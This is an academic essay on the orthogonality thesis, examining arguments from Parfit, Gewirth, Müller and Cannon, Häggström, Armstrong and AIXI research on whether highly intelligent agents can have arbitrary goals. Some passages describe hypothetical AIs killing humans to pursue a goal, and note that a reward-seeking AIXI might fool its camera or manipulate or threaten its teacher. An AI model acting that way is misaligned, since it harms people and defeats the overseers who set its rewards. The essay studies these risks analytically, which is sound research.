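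A superintelligence would need to understand human ethics to predict what people will do, so it is harder to see how it could avoid acquiring moral beliefs. But it could know what people believe without sharing those beliefs, as a historian can know a great deal about Aztec religion. The alien mind adds less support than the other two, because supposing that someone could build it to pursue any given goal comes close to assuming the thesis.

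Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital uses another of Hume's ideas, that we can't derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is. "It is sunny" doesn't imply "I ought to go outside" unless we also assume something like "it is better to be warm than cold". Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that we can answer many factual questions without deciding what is good, such as "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" and "Which plan would produce the most?"

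An agent could answer these questions and carry out the best plan without asking whether paperclips are valuable. It would have no view on the value of human life, so it would not disagree with us about it. If it took people apart for their atoms, that would be evidence that doing so produces more paperclips, but not that paperclips are as valuable as people. The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't require moral relativism.

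Yudkowsky recognises that a careless version of this argument, which says only that different causes could give a mind different preferences, has the same weakness as the argument from the number of possible minds. It would also support the possibility of minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. But a mind that gets arithmetic wrong will make other errors, such as miscounting its steel, whereas a strange preference need not affect its predictions about steel.

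An agent must also rank experiments and questions to decide which ones to run or think about. A paperclip maximizer can rank them by how much the answers would help it make paperclips.

### Future-Tuesday-Indifference

Some philosophers think that a preference can be irrational even when it doesn't rest on a factual mistake. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains normally, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than the slightest pain on any other day. He doesn't believe that Tuesday's pain will hurt less, and when Tuesday arrives he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference and considers it irrational. If he is right, perhaps wanting only paperclips is irrational too, and a sufficiently intelligent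 agent would notice.

Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, since the man might be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense even if he is. Philosophers sometimes distinguish procedural rationality, which includes being consistent and weighing evidence properly, from substantive rationality, which means caring about what one has reason to care about. Someone could consider a paperclip maximizer substantively irrational and still expect it to be very good at making paperclips.

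Parfit's example also involves a conflict between the man's preferences on different days. Suppose he expects a mild headache on Wednesday. On Monday he would pay to exchange it for agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to change back, leaving him with the original headache and less money. If he were intelligent, he would foresee this on Monday and make the exchange irreversible. His plan would be faultless by the preferences he had on Monday, but he would spend Tuesday in agony. A paperclip maximizer wants the same thing every day, so if something is wrong with its goal, it isn't this kind of conflict.

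A defender of the objection might answer that a general intelligence should be good at recognising reasons as well as at planning. Human history offers some support, since evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but people have since decided that many of their inherited urges are not worth following. However, when we reject an urge, we are often guided by something else we care about, such as fairness or other people's suffering. A mind with only one final goal would have no other concern to guide it in rejecting that goal.

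### Gewirth's argument from agency

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the bare fact of being an agent, without assuming that the agent cares about anyone else. Armstrong mentions his argument as one reason why some people expect any sufficiently intelligent being to behave morally. In outline, Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) argues as follows:

1. When I act for a purpose, I regard that purpose as good.
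2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them, meaning that others ought not to take them from me.
4. My reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every other such agent has the same right.

Gewirth's conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, is that every agent must respect others' rights to freedom and well-being as well as its own. He argues that an agent that rejects this principle contradicts itself.

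The third step is doubtful. A paperclip maximizer needs us not to interfere with it and will try to stop us, but it doesn't have to think that our interference is wrong. If it never claims a right for itself, it can deny us one without contradiction.

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hopes that logicians can turn Gewirth's reasoning into a formally verified proof. No AI, however intelligent, can square the circle with a ruler and compass, because doing so is provably impossible, and Kornai wants to bind AIs to morality in the same way. But a proof of Gewirth's principle would show only that nobody could consistently reject it, so an AI that tolerated contradiction could still do so. Kornai concedes that contradiction is a fairly mild pain and that agents live with it all the time. He also worries that AIs might not recognise humans as agents of the relevant kind, given how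 often we disregard the principle ourselves.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the thesis for one kind of intelligence but doubt it for another. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

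They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is what Bostrom means by the word. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning between premises.

Using general intelligence throughout would fix this, but Müller and Cannon think it would make the second premise doubtful. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so an AI that exceeded us in nearly every domain should be able to do so too. Using instrumental intelligence throughout creates a different problem, because a chess program that only evaluates chess moves is not a threat to anyone. To become one, it would have to consider the rest of the world, and an AI that can do this should also be able to reflect on its goal.

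Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a greatly improved Go-playing AI. People who worry about such machines assume it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they seem to assume it could not realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to draw the line there.

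Their own comparison between a foot soldier and a general suggests that the line is less arbitrary than they think. The soldier looks for good ways to follow an order, while the general keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general can think far more broadly than the soldier, but when she gives up a battle she changes only an instrumental goal and still wants to win the war. In the same way, a Go-playing AI could think about electricity, bribery and human psychology and still aim to win at Go.

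In his reply, Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal but doubts that it would often change that goal. To decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, the AI needs some standard for comparing them. While it is still a paperclip maximizer, its standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is usually a bad idea.

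Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is too intelligent to conclude that it is. He argues that a superintelligence could, in the same way, be able to consider "killing all humans has negative utility" but unable to conclude that it is true. To an AI that cares only about Go, negative utility means fewer wins at Go, so the statement is false if killing all humans doesn't affect its wins.

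This answer is too easy on its own, because people who call killing everyone bad are not talking about Go. Häggström therefore gives the statement a fixed meaning, such as that killing everyone would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The AI could work out that this is true, but it would still need a reason to care.

If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, the AI would have that reason, and Häggström admits that most of his reply would then fail. He also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular. He argued that an AI that gave up paperclips for something worthier could not really have had paperclips as its final goal, but this assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

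Müller and Cannon's charge of invalidity fails because an AI can think very broadly about means while keeping the same end. Their doubt that every general intelligence would keep its goals is more plausible, since people often revise theirs without any fixed standard. Häggström suggests that people do this because they are confused about what they want, whereas his imagined AI knows exactly what it wants. But he only stipulates this about the AI, and a real one might be as confused as we are. *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) argues that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. That would matter for predicting what AIs will do, but the possibility claim requires only that some highly intelligent agents don't change their goals in this way.

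### Is the thesis true by definition?

If intelligence just means skill at achieving goals, it may seem trivially true that intelligence can serve any goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that classical decision theory assumes that an agent's knowledge and values are separate.

The ordinary word "intelligence" may also carry a judgement about goals. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Armstrong deliberately uses a thinner concept and shows how much wording can affect our intuitions. The claim that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality sounds plausible, while the claim that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would carry out the same task sounds ridiculous, even though both claims could be about the same machines.

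If we used the thick meaning of "intelligent", which requires sensible goals, a paperclip maximizer would not count as intelligent, and the orthogonality thesis would be false by definition. But we would need another word for the machine's ability to design factories and outwit people, and we could still ask whether that ability can be combined with any goal.

The thin meaning of "intelligence", which leaves out final goals, doesn't settle the question either. It means we can't infer an agent's goals from the word "intelligent", but it doesn't tell us whether a mind with a particular goal could be intelligent in this sense. Similarly, we can define a car's speed without mentioning fuel, but how fast a car can go still depends on its fuel.

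Bostrom claims only that a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal is logically possible, which follows largely from his definition of intelligence. Whether such an agent could physically exist is an empirical question. A sceptic on Arbital points out that even the claim that it could exist would be empty if we counted as goals only those that powerful agents can have. The claim has content only if we specify the goals first and then ask whether a capable agent could have them.

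According to Dung, evidence that an agent must have certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities would count against the orthogonality thesis. He discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that comes close to this. Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant facts may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, removing an AI's moral sensitivity might seriously damage its general intelligence.

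Dung replies that an AI could be excellent at moral reasoning without wanting to act on it. This works if Railton's "responsiveness" means recognising morally relevant facts, but not if it also means caring about them. If it does include caring, researchers would have to find out whether a learning system can lose the caring and keep the intelligence. Even if it can't, a mind built some other way might still be a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer, and Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence would have to be moral.

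## Can the possibility claim be proved by construction?

A proof by construction shows that something exists by producing an example of it or a method for making one. To prove the orthogonality thesis this way, one would describe a highly intelligent agent whose goal can be changed, and show that it stays highly intelligent whatever goal it is given. Mathematicians have come close to this for ideal agents with unlimited computing power. Armstrong's argument tries to extend this work to machines that people could build.

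### Counting possible minds

The argument from the number of possible minds is not a proof by construction, because someone can make it without describing any particular mind. It would support the possibility of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 as much as that of minds that want paperclips, and a sceptic could expect both kinds to be too weak or defective to matter.

A huge number of candidates doesn't help if what we are looking for is impossible. There are 2^1,000,000 programs that are a million bits long, but none of them can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

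A commenter on Arbital gave circular preferences as another example. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each exchange and end up where it started, so it is hard to see how it could be very powerful. Yet the argument from the number of possible minds supports the existence of powerful agents with circular preferences just as well as it supports that of paperclip maximizers. Yudkowsky replied that the argument may be too crude to do more than loosen our intuitions.

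He thinks the comparison with 2 + 2 = 5 fails because of how agents work. We know of otherwise effective agent designs that take a goal as an input, but of none that take as an input what the agent should think 2 + 2 equals.

### The AIXI equation

The best-known design that takes a goal as an input is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal learner, not a program that anyone can run. AIXI and its environment take turns for a fixed number of cycles, m. In each cycle k, AIXI chooses an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent on one line:

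aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- ℓ(q) is the length in bits of q, a program that might be running the environment. The term 2^(−ℓ(q)) gives shorter programs more weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.
- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last Σ keeps only the programs that, given AIXI's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards in the history that AIXI is considering.
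- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the last cycle.
- Each Σ over an observation and a reward averages over what might happen next, and each max assumes that AIXI will then choose the best action. The two alternate because AIXI will see the result of each action before it chooses another.
- The arg max at the front picks the action with the highest expected total.

AIXI learns because a program that conflicts with what it has seen drops out of the last sum.

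The term in square brackets determines AIXI's goal. A designer can keep this term and send AIXI rewards based on the goal, such as +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. Alternatively, the designer can drop rewards and replace the term with u, a utility function that assigns a number to the whole history of actions and observations.

For example, suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far, and one is 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Action A will make 10 paperclips appear on its camera if the longer program is correct, and none otherwise. Action B will make 4 appear if the shorter program is correct, and none otherwise. If u counts the paperclips that AIXI sees, A scores 10 × 0.2 = 2 and B scores 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so AIXI chooses B. If u instead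 subtracts a point for each paperclip, the probabilities stay the same but the scores become −2 and −3.2, so AIXI chooses A.

### Which goals fit into the equation?

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that this replacement works for a large class of goals. If u is continuous, there is an optimal policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action after every possible history and does at least as well by u as any other rule. This is the closest recent result to a formal proof of the possibility claim.

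"Continuous" here means that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Wyeth and Hutter show why some such condition is necessary. In their example, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Pressing one step later is always better, but an agent that never presses earns nothing. This goal therefore has no optimal policy, even though it is easy to state and an agent can get as close as it likes to a reward of 1.

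A plain count of paperclips causes a different problem if the count has no upper limit. Suppose that for every positive integer n there is a hypothesis with probability 1/2ⁿ on which a plan yields 2ⁿ paperclips. Each hypothesis adds 1 to the expected total, and there are infinitely many hypotheses, so the expected total is infinite. If another plan also has an infinite expected total, the agent cannot rank the two. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved that, under some assumptions about the agent's hypotheses, the expected utility of every policy is undefined when the utility function is unbounded. De Blanc admits that one of these assumptions may not be plausible.

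Wyeth and Hutter's theorem avoids this because a continuous utility function on these histories always has an upper limit. We can give a paperclip maximizer such a function by making each paperclip it sees in one cycle worth half as much as one it saw in the cycle before. Its camera can show only a limited number of paperclips at once, so total utility has an upper limit, and the distant future hardly affects it. The agent still prefers more paperclips to fewer in any cycle, but it will give up many late ones for a few early ones.

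### AIXItl and its cost

No program can calculate AIXI's actions exactly. The last sum in the equation depends on what every possible program would output, and some programs run forever without producing their next output. A computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but in general nobody could tell when it had settled.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore designed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Unlike the programs q in the equation, these are candidate agents. Each one proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will collect. AIXItl works as follows:

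1. Write out every string of a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its future reward.
2. Discard any of these programs that is longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs. If one takes more than t steps, stop it and set its estimate to zero.
4. Carry out the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

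The proofs stop a bad program from winning by wildly overestimating how well it will do. Hutter's theorem is that, in every cycle, AIXItl's justified estimate is at least as high as that of any other program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This guarantee is limited, because a program that acts brilliantly but has no proof of a good estimate will lose to a mediocre one that has such a proof. The winner may also have to continue a strategy that a different program began, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's game of chess.

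AIXItl's time per cycle grows in proportion to 2^l × t. If l is 1,000 bits, the size of about 125 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 10^301, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Checking the proofs at the start usually takes even longer. AIXItl is a program in the mathematical sense, but no physical computer could run it with useful values of l and t.

Changing the quantity that the candidate programs estimate would give AIXItl another goal and leave the factor of 2^l the same. However, the method works only if programs can prove good estimates for the goal, and nothing guarantees that this is equally easy for every goal.

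Programmers have built much rougher approximations of AIXI. Hutter describes one, called MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This shows that one learner can pursue several different rewards, though all were scores in small games.

### Inputs and environments

Even with a free choice of u, AIXI's goal only scores its own history. A version that counts paperclips counts the ones it observes, and holding a photograph of paperclips in front of its camera may be easier than building a factory. Hutter expects a reward-seeking AIXI to manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. The theorem about optimal policies therefore doesn't cover an agent whose goal is for paperclips to exist whether or not it sees them.

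AIXI also treats itself as outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions. It considers only environments that a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI.

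The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, using the same rules for both. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this can fail even in an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. If an adversary chooses the actions cleverly enough, the agent never reliably learns the pattern. However, the agent might never choose such actions itself, and a standard adjustment to its probabilities lets it learn any environment without randomness.

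Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a more thorough repair, in which the agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, but it still needs unlimited computing power, and they don't know how it would handle self-improvement. None of these problems or repairs depends on what the agent is rewarded for.

### The choice of prior

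AIXI's starting beliefs about which environments are likely depend on the choice of universal machine U, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. For an agent that only predicts, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds for AIXI.

Their main example is the dogmatic prior. For any policy that a program can follow, however silly, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever after one deviation. A suitable choice of U makes AIXI about 99 per cent confident that it is in this environment. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, AIXI expects at most about 0.0099 from deviating, so it will follow the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It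 never discovers its mistake, because while it follows the policy it sees exactly what it would see if there were no penalty for deviating.

In a game of predicting bits, for example, AIXI might follow a policy that gets every third bit right and earns an average of 1/3, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. For some choices of the machine U, doing nothing is very nearly the most intelligent policy by a standard measure based on U. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, also describes a prior that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

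Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of U. They also show that for any given policy, no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, because one can always invent an environment that rewards the given policy and punishes the rest. This property was supposed to distinguish AIXI, but every policy has it. Making the agent explore more helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

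A bad prior is a better analogue of believing 2 + 2 = 5 than a strange goal is, since it can ruin AIXI's performance whatever its designer wanted. But the prior and the goal can interact. An agent that has the dogmatic prior and wants as little reward as possible will disobey immediately, because it expects disobedience to bring zero reward forever. If the threat is false, it will soon receive a nonzero reward and abandon the belief, while an agent that wants reward will keep obeying and never find out. With the same prior and the same world, one goal can therefore produce a more capable agent than another. This doesn't refute the possibility claim, because we are free to choose a suitable prior for each goal.

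A recent attempted refutation also relies on the dependence on U. Bennett's 2025 preprint, *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, offers what the abstract calls a "rudimentary proof" that intelligence and goals are not independent. Bennett regards U as a form of embodiment because it interprets everything AIXI does, and argues that every agent's intelligence similarly depends on its embodiment. Bennett attacks the "strong orthogonality thesis" in the first version of the abstract, then drops the word "strong" in the second but keeps the same definition.

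Leike and Hutter's theorems support Bennett's premise about AIXI. But the possibility claim allows a different body for each goal, just as it allows a different prior. Refuting it would require a goal that could not be combined with high intelligence in any body. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, from August 2026, argues from how minds evolved and offers no formal proof.

### From ideal agents to real ones

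Armstrong begins with AIXI, which he notes works with any reward signal. He adds a second ideal agent, a supercomputer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside it. In an earlier draft, Armstrong called the thesis "trivially true" in the extreme theoretical case. In the published paper he wrote only "seems true", which is better. He also describes AIXI as more successful than any other agent, up to a constant. Leike and Hutter's later results show that this claim is too strong.

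Christiano, commenting on Arbital, thought that orthogonality probably holds for unbounded agents and that this was the only robust argument for the thesis. He added that this argument does not address efficiency and that even the unbounded case is "a bit dicey". Yudkowsky answered that we know of no reason why an ideal agent that maximises happiness should have a practical counterpart while one that maximises paperclips has none. This makes it reasonable to expect both counterparts, but does not prove that either exists.

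Armstrong tries to extend the claim from idealized agents to ones that could exist, using a thought experiment. He imagines an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and a goal G, that has to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. The agent would design the most effective one possible. The agent itself can't exist, but if it would succeed, then the AI it designs is possible.

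The deduction is valid, but it assumes the disputed claim that a highly intelligent agent with goal G is possible. A perfect designer will find such an agent if one is possible, but otherwise it will build the best substitute, which might be rather stupid. The designer might also get better results from an agent with a different goal, just as a factory owner who wants paperclips can hire people who want wages.

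Armstrong then lists what someone who denies the thesis must assert. There must be some goal G for which all of the following are true:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited resources, intelligence and time would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
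4. A human society with plentiful resources and a strong motivation to achieve G could not achieve it.
5. The same is true of any alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient real-world intelligence to follow G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an intelligence.

Armstrong says himself that the other claims on the list all derive from the first, so the denial is less extreme than the list makes it look. Someone with good grounds for believing that no such algorithm can exist needs no further argument to conclude that nobody could design, train or evolve one. The list is useful mainly because it gives us more familiar cases in which to test our intuitions.

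Armstrong finds the claim about human society especially implausible, since people can organise themselves to achieve almost anything. He suggests that a truthful and powerful being could motivate us to design an AI by promising great rewards for success and destruction for failure. But a society working under that threat would have survival as its final goal and G only as an instrumental one. Its success would show that G is tractable, but not that an intelligent agent could want G for its own sake.

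### Human-level machines

Armstrong next assumes that we can build human-level AIs and asks which goals we could give them. He has several methods, each meant to extend the range of these goals.

He starts with goals that people already have. If we could copy a human brain into a computer, the copy would have that person's goals, and human goals range from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves. We could then push the goals further, for example by rewarding the saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, we could edit the mind of a charity worker devoted to saving distant lives, replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". This argument does not show that the edit would leave the rest of the mind intact.

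Instrumental goals vary even more widely than final ones, since people will file papers, walk dogs or bomb villages if someone pays or threatens them. Armstrong proposes building such a threat into a single machine. One part is a human-level AI that cares most about its own survival. The other part checks whether the AI is meeting some measurable goal and punishes it if it isn't. The checking part can be quite stupid, and the threat doesn't make the AI any less intelligent.

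It is debatable whether the combined machine has the measurable goal as its final goal, since its intelligent part only wants to survive. Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The combined machine passes this test. Armstrong also suggests that a humanlike part would come to adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors.

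Armstrong's remaining methods are to change an agent randomly and then restore the ability it lost, to build an agent that exists only to frustrate another agent's plans, and to join two agents that negotiate a shared goal. He concludes that we could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any goal that humans can understand. The variety of methods makes this plausible, because one method may produce a goal that another can't. But nobody has shown that the methods together cover every such goal, so the conclusion doesn't follow deductively.

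### Superintelligent machines

Armstrong's main construction for superintelligence connects a human-level AI with goal G to an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. The human-level AI queries the Oracle about what would happen if it took various actions, then takes the one that best achieves G. Armstrong argues that the two together are a superintelligent AI with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must deny that we could build an Oracle.

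The construction needs an Oracle that can find good plans as well as predict their results. If a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, there are 2^100 possible plans, or about 10^30, which is too many for a human-level AI to ask about one by one. It would have to ask the Oracle which plan best achieves G. Armstrong would presumably reply that any superintelligence must already be able to design plans, predict their results and choose between them. It would be strange if this general skill worked for some goals but not for others.

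This is Armstrong's most persuasive argument about superintelligent machines. If an Oracle can find good plans for any measurable goal, and if the pair counts as one agent, the conclusion follows. But a convinced opponent will reject the Oracle, arguing that a mind can't become so good at planning without certain goals of its own. Armstrong makes that position look odd but doesn't prove it false.

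He also argues against convergence, the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. According to Armstrong, its defenders must accept the following for the vast majority of goals G:

- A superintelligence with goal G is possible.
- There could be an entity with goal G that is able to build a superintelligence.
- Every attempt by that entity to build a superintelligence with goal G would fail, and the result would have some other goal.
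- This would happen even if the entity knew about the danger and tried to prevent it.
- An entity with goal G that made itself more intelligent could not keep G.

Designers with a goal usually have a reason to protect it, since a successor with a different goal would be less likely to achieve theirs. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. These points make convergence unlikely, but the argument relies on Armstrong's earlier conclusions. An opponent who rejects the Oracle and the designer thought experiment need not grant that a superintelligence with goal G is possible. An agent determined to keep its goal might also fail to do so, and whether it could succeed is a question about reflective stability. Armstrong admits that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, since a few kinds of goal might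 be out of reach even if most are not.

### Which version does each construction establish?

| Argument | Version it bears on | How far it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Counting possible minds | Ultraweak version | Makes it plausible |
| AIXI with a free utility function | Bostrom's logical possibility | Proves it for continuous goals about the agent's own history, relative to a choice of prior |
| AIXItl | Logical possibility for agents that a program can specify | Proves a guarantee against rivals that can prove their estimates |
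| Ideal designer | Weak form, if "possible" means physically possible | Assumes that the designer would succeed |
| Combined human-level AIs | Armstrong's "little constraint" thesis at human level | Makes it plausible if we can build human-level AIs |
| Oracle joined to an agent | Weak form for measurable goals | Follows if such an Oracle is possible and the pair is one agent |
| Case against convergence | Denial of convergence | Makes it plausible, given the earlier steps |

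AIXI also satisfies two other claims from the classification. It has Millidge's orthogonality at runtime, because someone could replace u between two cycles and AIXI would pursue the new goal with all its old knowledge. It fits the weak environment-relative form of Miller and colleagues, which needs only one environment in which a goal can last, because AIXI's definition assumes that nothing can interfere with the agent.

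None of the constructions establishes Yudkowsky's strong form. An agent with unlimited computing power never has to be efficient, and AIXItl is so inefficient that any extra computation an unusual goal required would be undetectable.

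## How complex can an agent's goal be?

AIXI can take almost any continuous utility function partly because the function doesn't have to fit in a physical memory. A real agent has to store its goal, check how well its plans serve that goal, and act on the result. Bostrom's first two exceptions concern storing a goal and acting on it. Armstrong adds the time that checking takes. He excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, and goals that the agent would need twenty years to look up each time it consulted them. He says an agent with such a goal couldn't function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale.

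### Description length

The description length of a goal, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) applies this measure to utility functions. A program that counts paperclips may be fairly long, since it has to recognise a paperclip, but it is far shorter than a list that assigns a separate utility to every possible arrangement of matter.

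Like AIXI's prior, the measure depends on the choice of machine. An engineer could build a machine on which a single bit stands for a very complicated goal, but then the complexity would be in the machine. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a more general form of this problem. We can explain the same behaviour with a planner that contains every action and ignores its goal, which can then be as simple as the number zero, or with a simple planner and a complicated goal that rewards exactly those actions. We can also divide the complexity between the two in any proportion. It is therefore safest to count all of an agent's bits, including its code, when we ask what fits into it.

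*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also mentions Kolmogorov complexity, but it gives an agent a low grade for "goal complexity" if the agent pursues a single goal fairly directly, and a higher one if it breaks a complex goal into subgoals. By that standard, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would probably get a high grade, even though its final goal has a short description.

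### Counting goals

A memory of M bits can be in 2^M different states, so agents that differ only in those bits can have at most 2^M different goals. Now take 1,000 possible outcomes, and suppose that a goal does nothing except sort them into good and bad. There are two choices for each outcome, which makes 2^1000 possible goals. If M is 100, the largest share of them that could fit is:

2^100 / 2^1000 = 1 / 2^900

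That is about one in 10^271. Even an agent with 990 bits of memory could have at most one in 1,024 of these goals.

A world with a thousand outcomes is also very small. Ten lamps that can each be on or off have 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns. A list that marks every pattern as good or bad needs one bit per pattern, so each extra lamp doubles its length. For 300 lamps, the list would take about 2 × 10^90 bits. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that all the matter in the universe could register about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too. A list for 400 lamps would exceed even the larger figure, so no agent that could physically exist, including a superintelligent one, could store it.

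### What does "almost any goal" mean?

People who say that an AI could want almost anything don't usually have patternless goals in mind, but nearly all the ways of sorting outcomes are patternless. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the sortings of 1,000 outcomes has a description even eleven bits shorter than the plain list. An agent with a typical sorting as its goal might approve of lamp patterns 3, 17 and 18 and disapprove of 4 to 16, for no reason. If "more or less any final goal" meant nearly all of these sortings, the thesis would be false of every physical agent.

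"Almost any" therefore needs a measure that gives simple goals more weight. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) offers one possible model, which scores an agent by its performance across many environments, each with a goal built in. It halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of description length, much as AIXI does with programs. If we weighted goals this way, a 20-bit goal would count 2^980 times as much as a patternless 1,000-bit list.

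This weighting need not be arbitrary. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that it follows from treating every bit of a program as equally likely to be 0 or 1, since each extra bit then halves the chance of getting a particular program. Another participant sees no reason to expect this reasoning about idealised computers to apply to neural networks. That doubt matters for claims about how likely different goals are, but not for the claim that they are possible, which doesn't depend on probabilities.

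A worse problem is that the weighting gives nearly all the weight to the shortest goals. If human welfare took a million bits to specify, its weight would be so tiny that a claim about "almost every goal" could be true even if no agent could want human welfare. It is clearer to choose a maximum length and claim that, for every goal up to that length, some highly intelligent agent could have it. Armstrong does roughly this with the phrase "feasible complexity", but he doesn't give a number.

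### Does the limit matter for intelligent agents?

The writer Lincoln Cannon (2012) argues in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* that at least two of Bostrom's three supposedly weak constraints are strong. One is the memory constraint, because, he says, innumerable purposes are beyond any given agent's capacity.

The counting argument supports Cannon on the numbers. But the thesis is about pairing goals with levels of intelligence, and a goal that is too long for one agent may fit easily into a bigger one. If we arranged the goals on Bostrom's graph by description length, the memory constraint would mainly remove the corner where weak agents have complicated goals. The paperclip maximizer is in the opposite corner, with high intelligence and a simple goal. A clever agent can represent a simple goal, just as people can understand what a cow wants. The memory constraint therefore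 gives no reason to think that a clever agent must have a good goal, or even a complicated one.

Storage limits still have a small effect on capable agents' goals. Bostrom notes that an agent might discard part of its goal if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth.

### When does a stored goal belong to the agent?

Memory is also different from intelligence. If someone connected a thermostat to a warehouse full of hard drives containing a detailed account of human welfare, the thermostat would still just switch the heating on and off. For welfare to be its goal, it would have to use the account to choose what to do. This is Bostrom's integration constraint, which Cannon isn't sure he understands.

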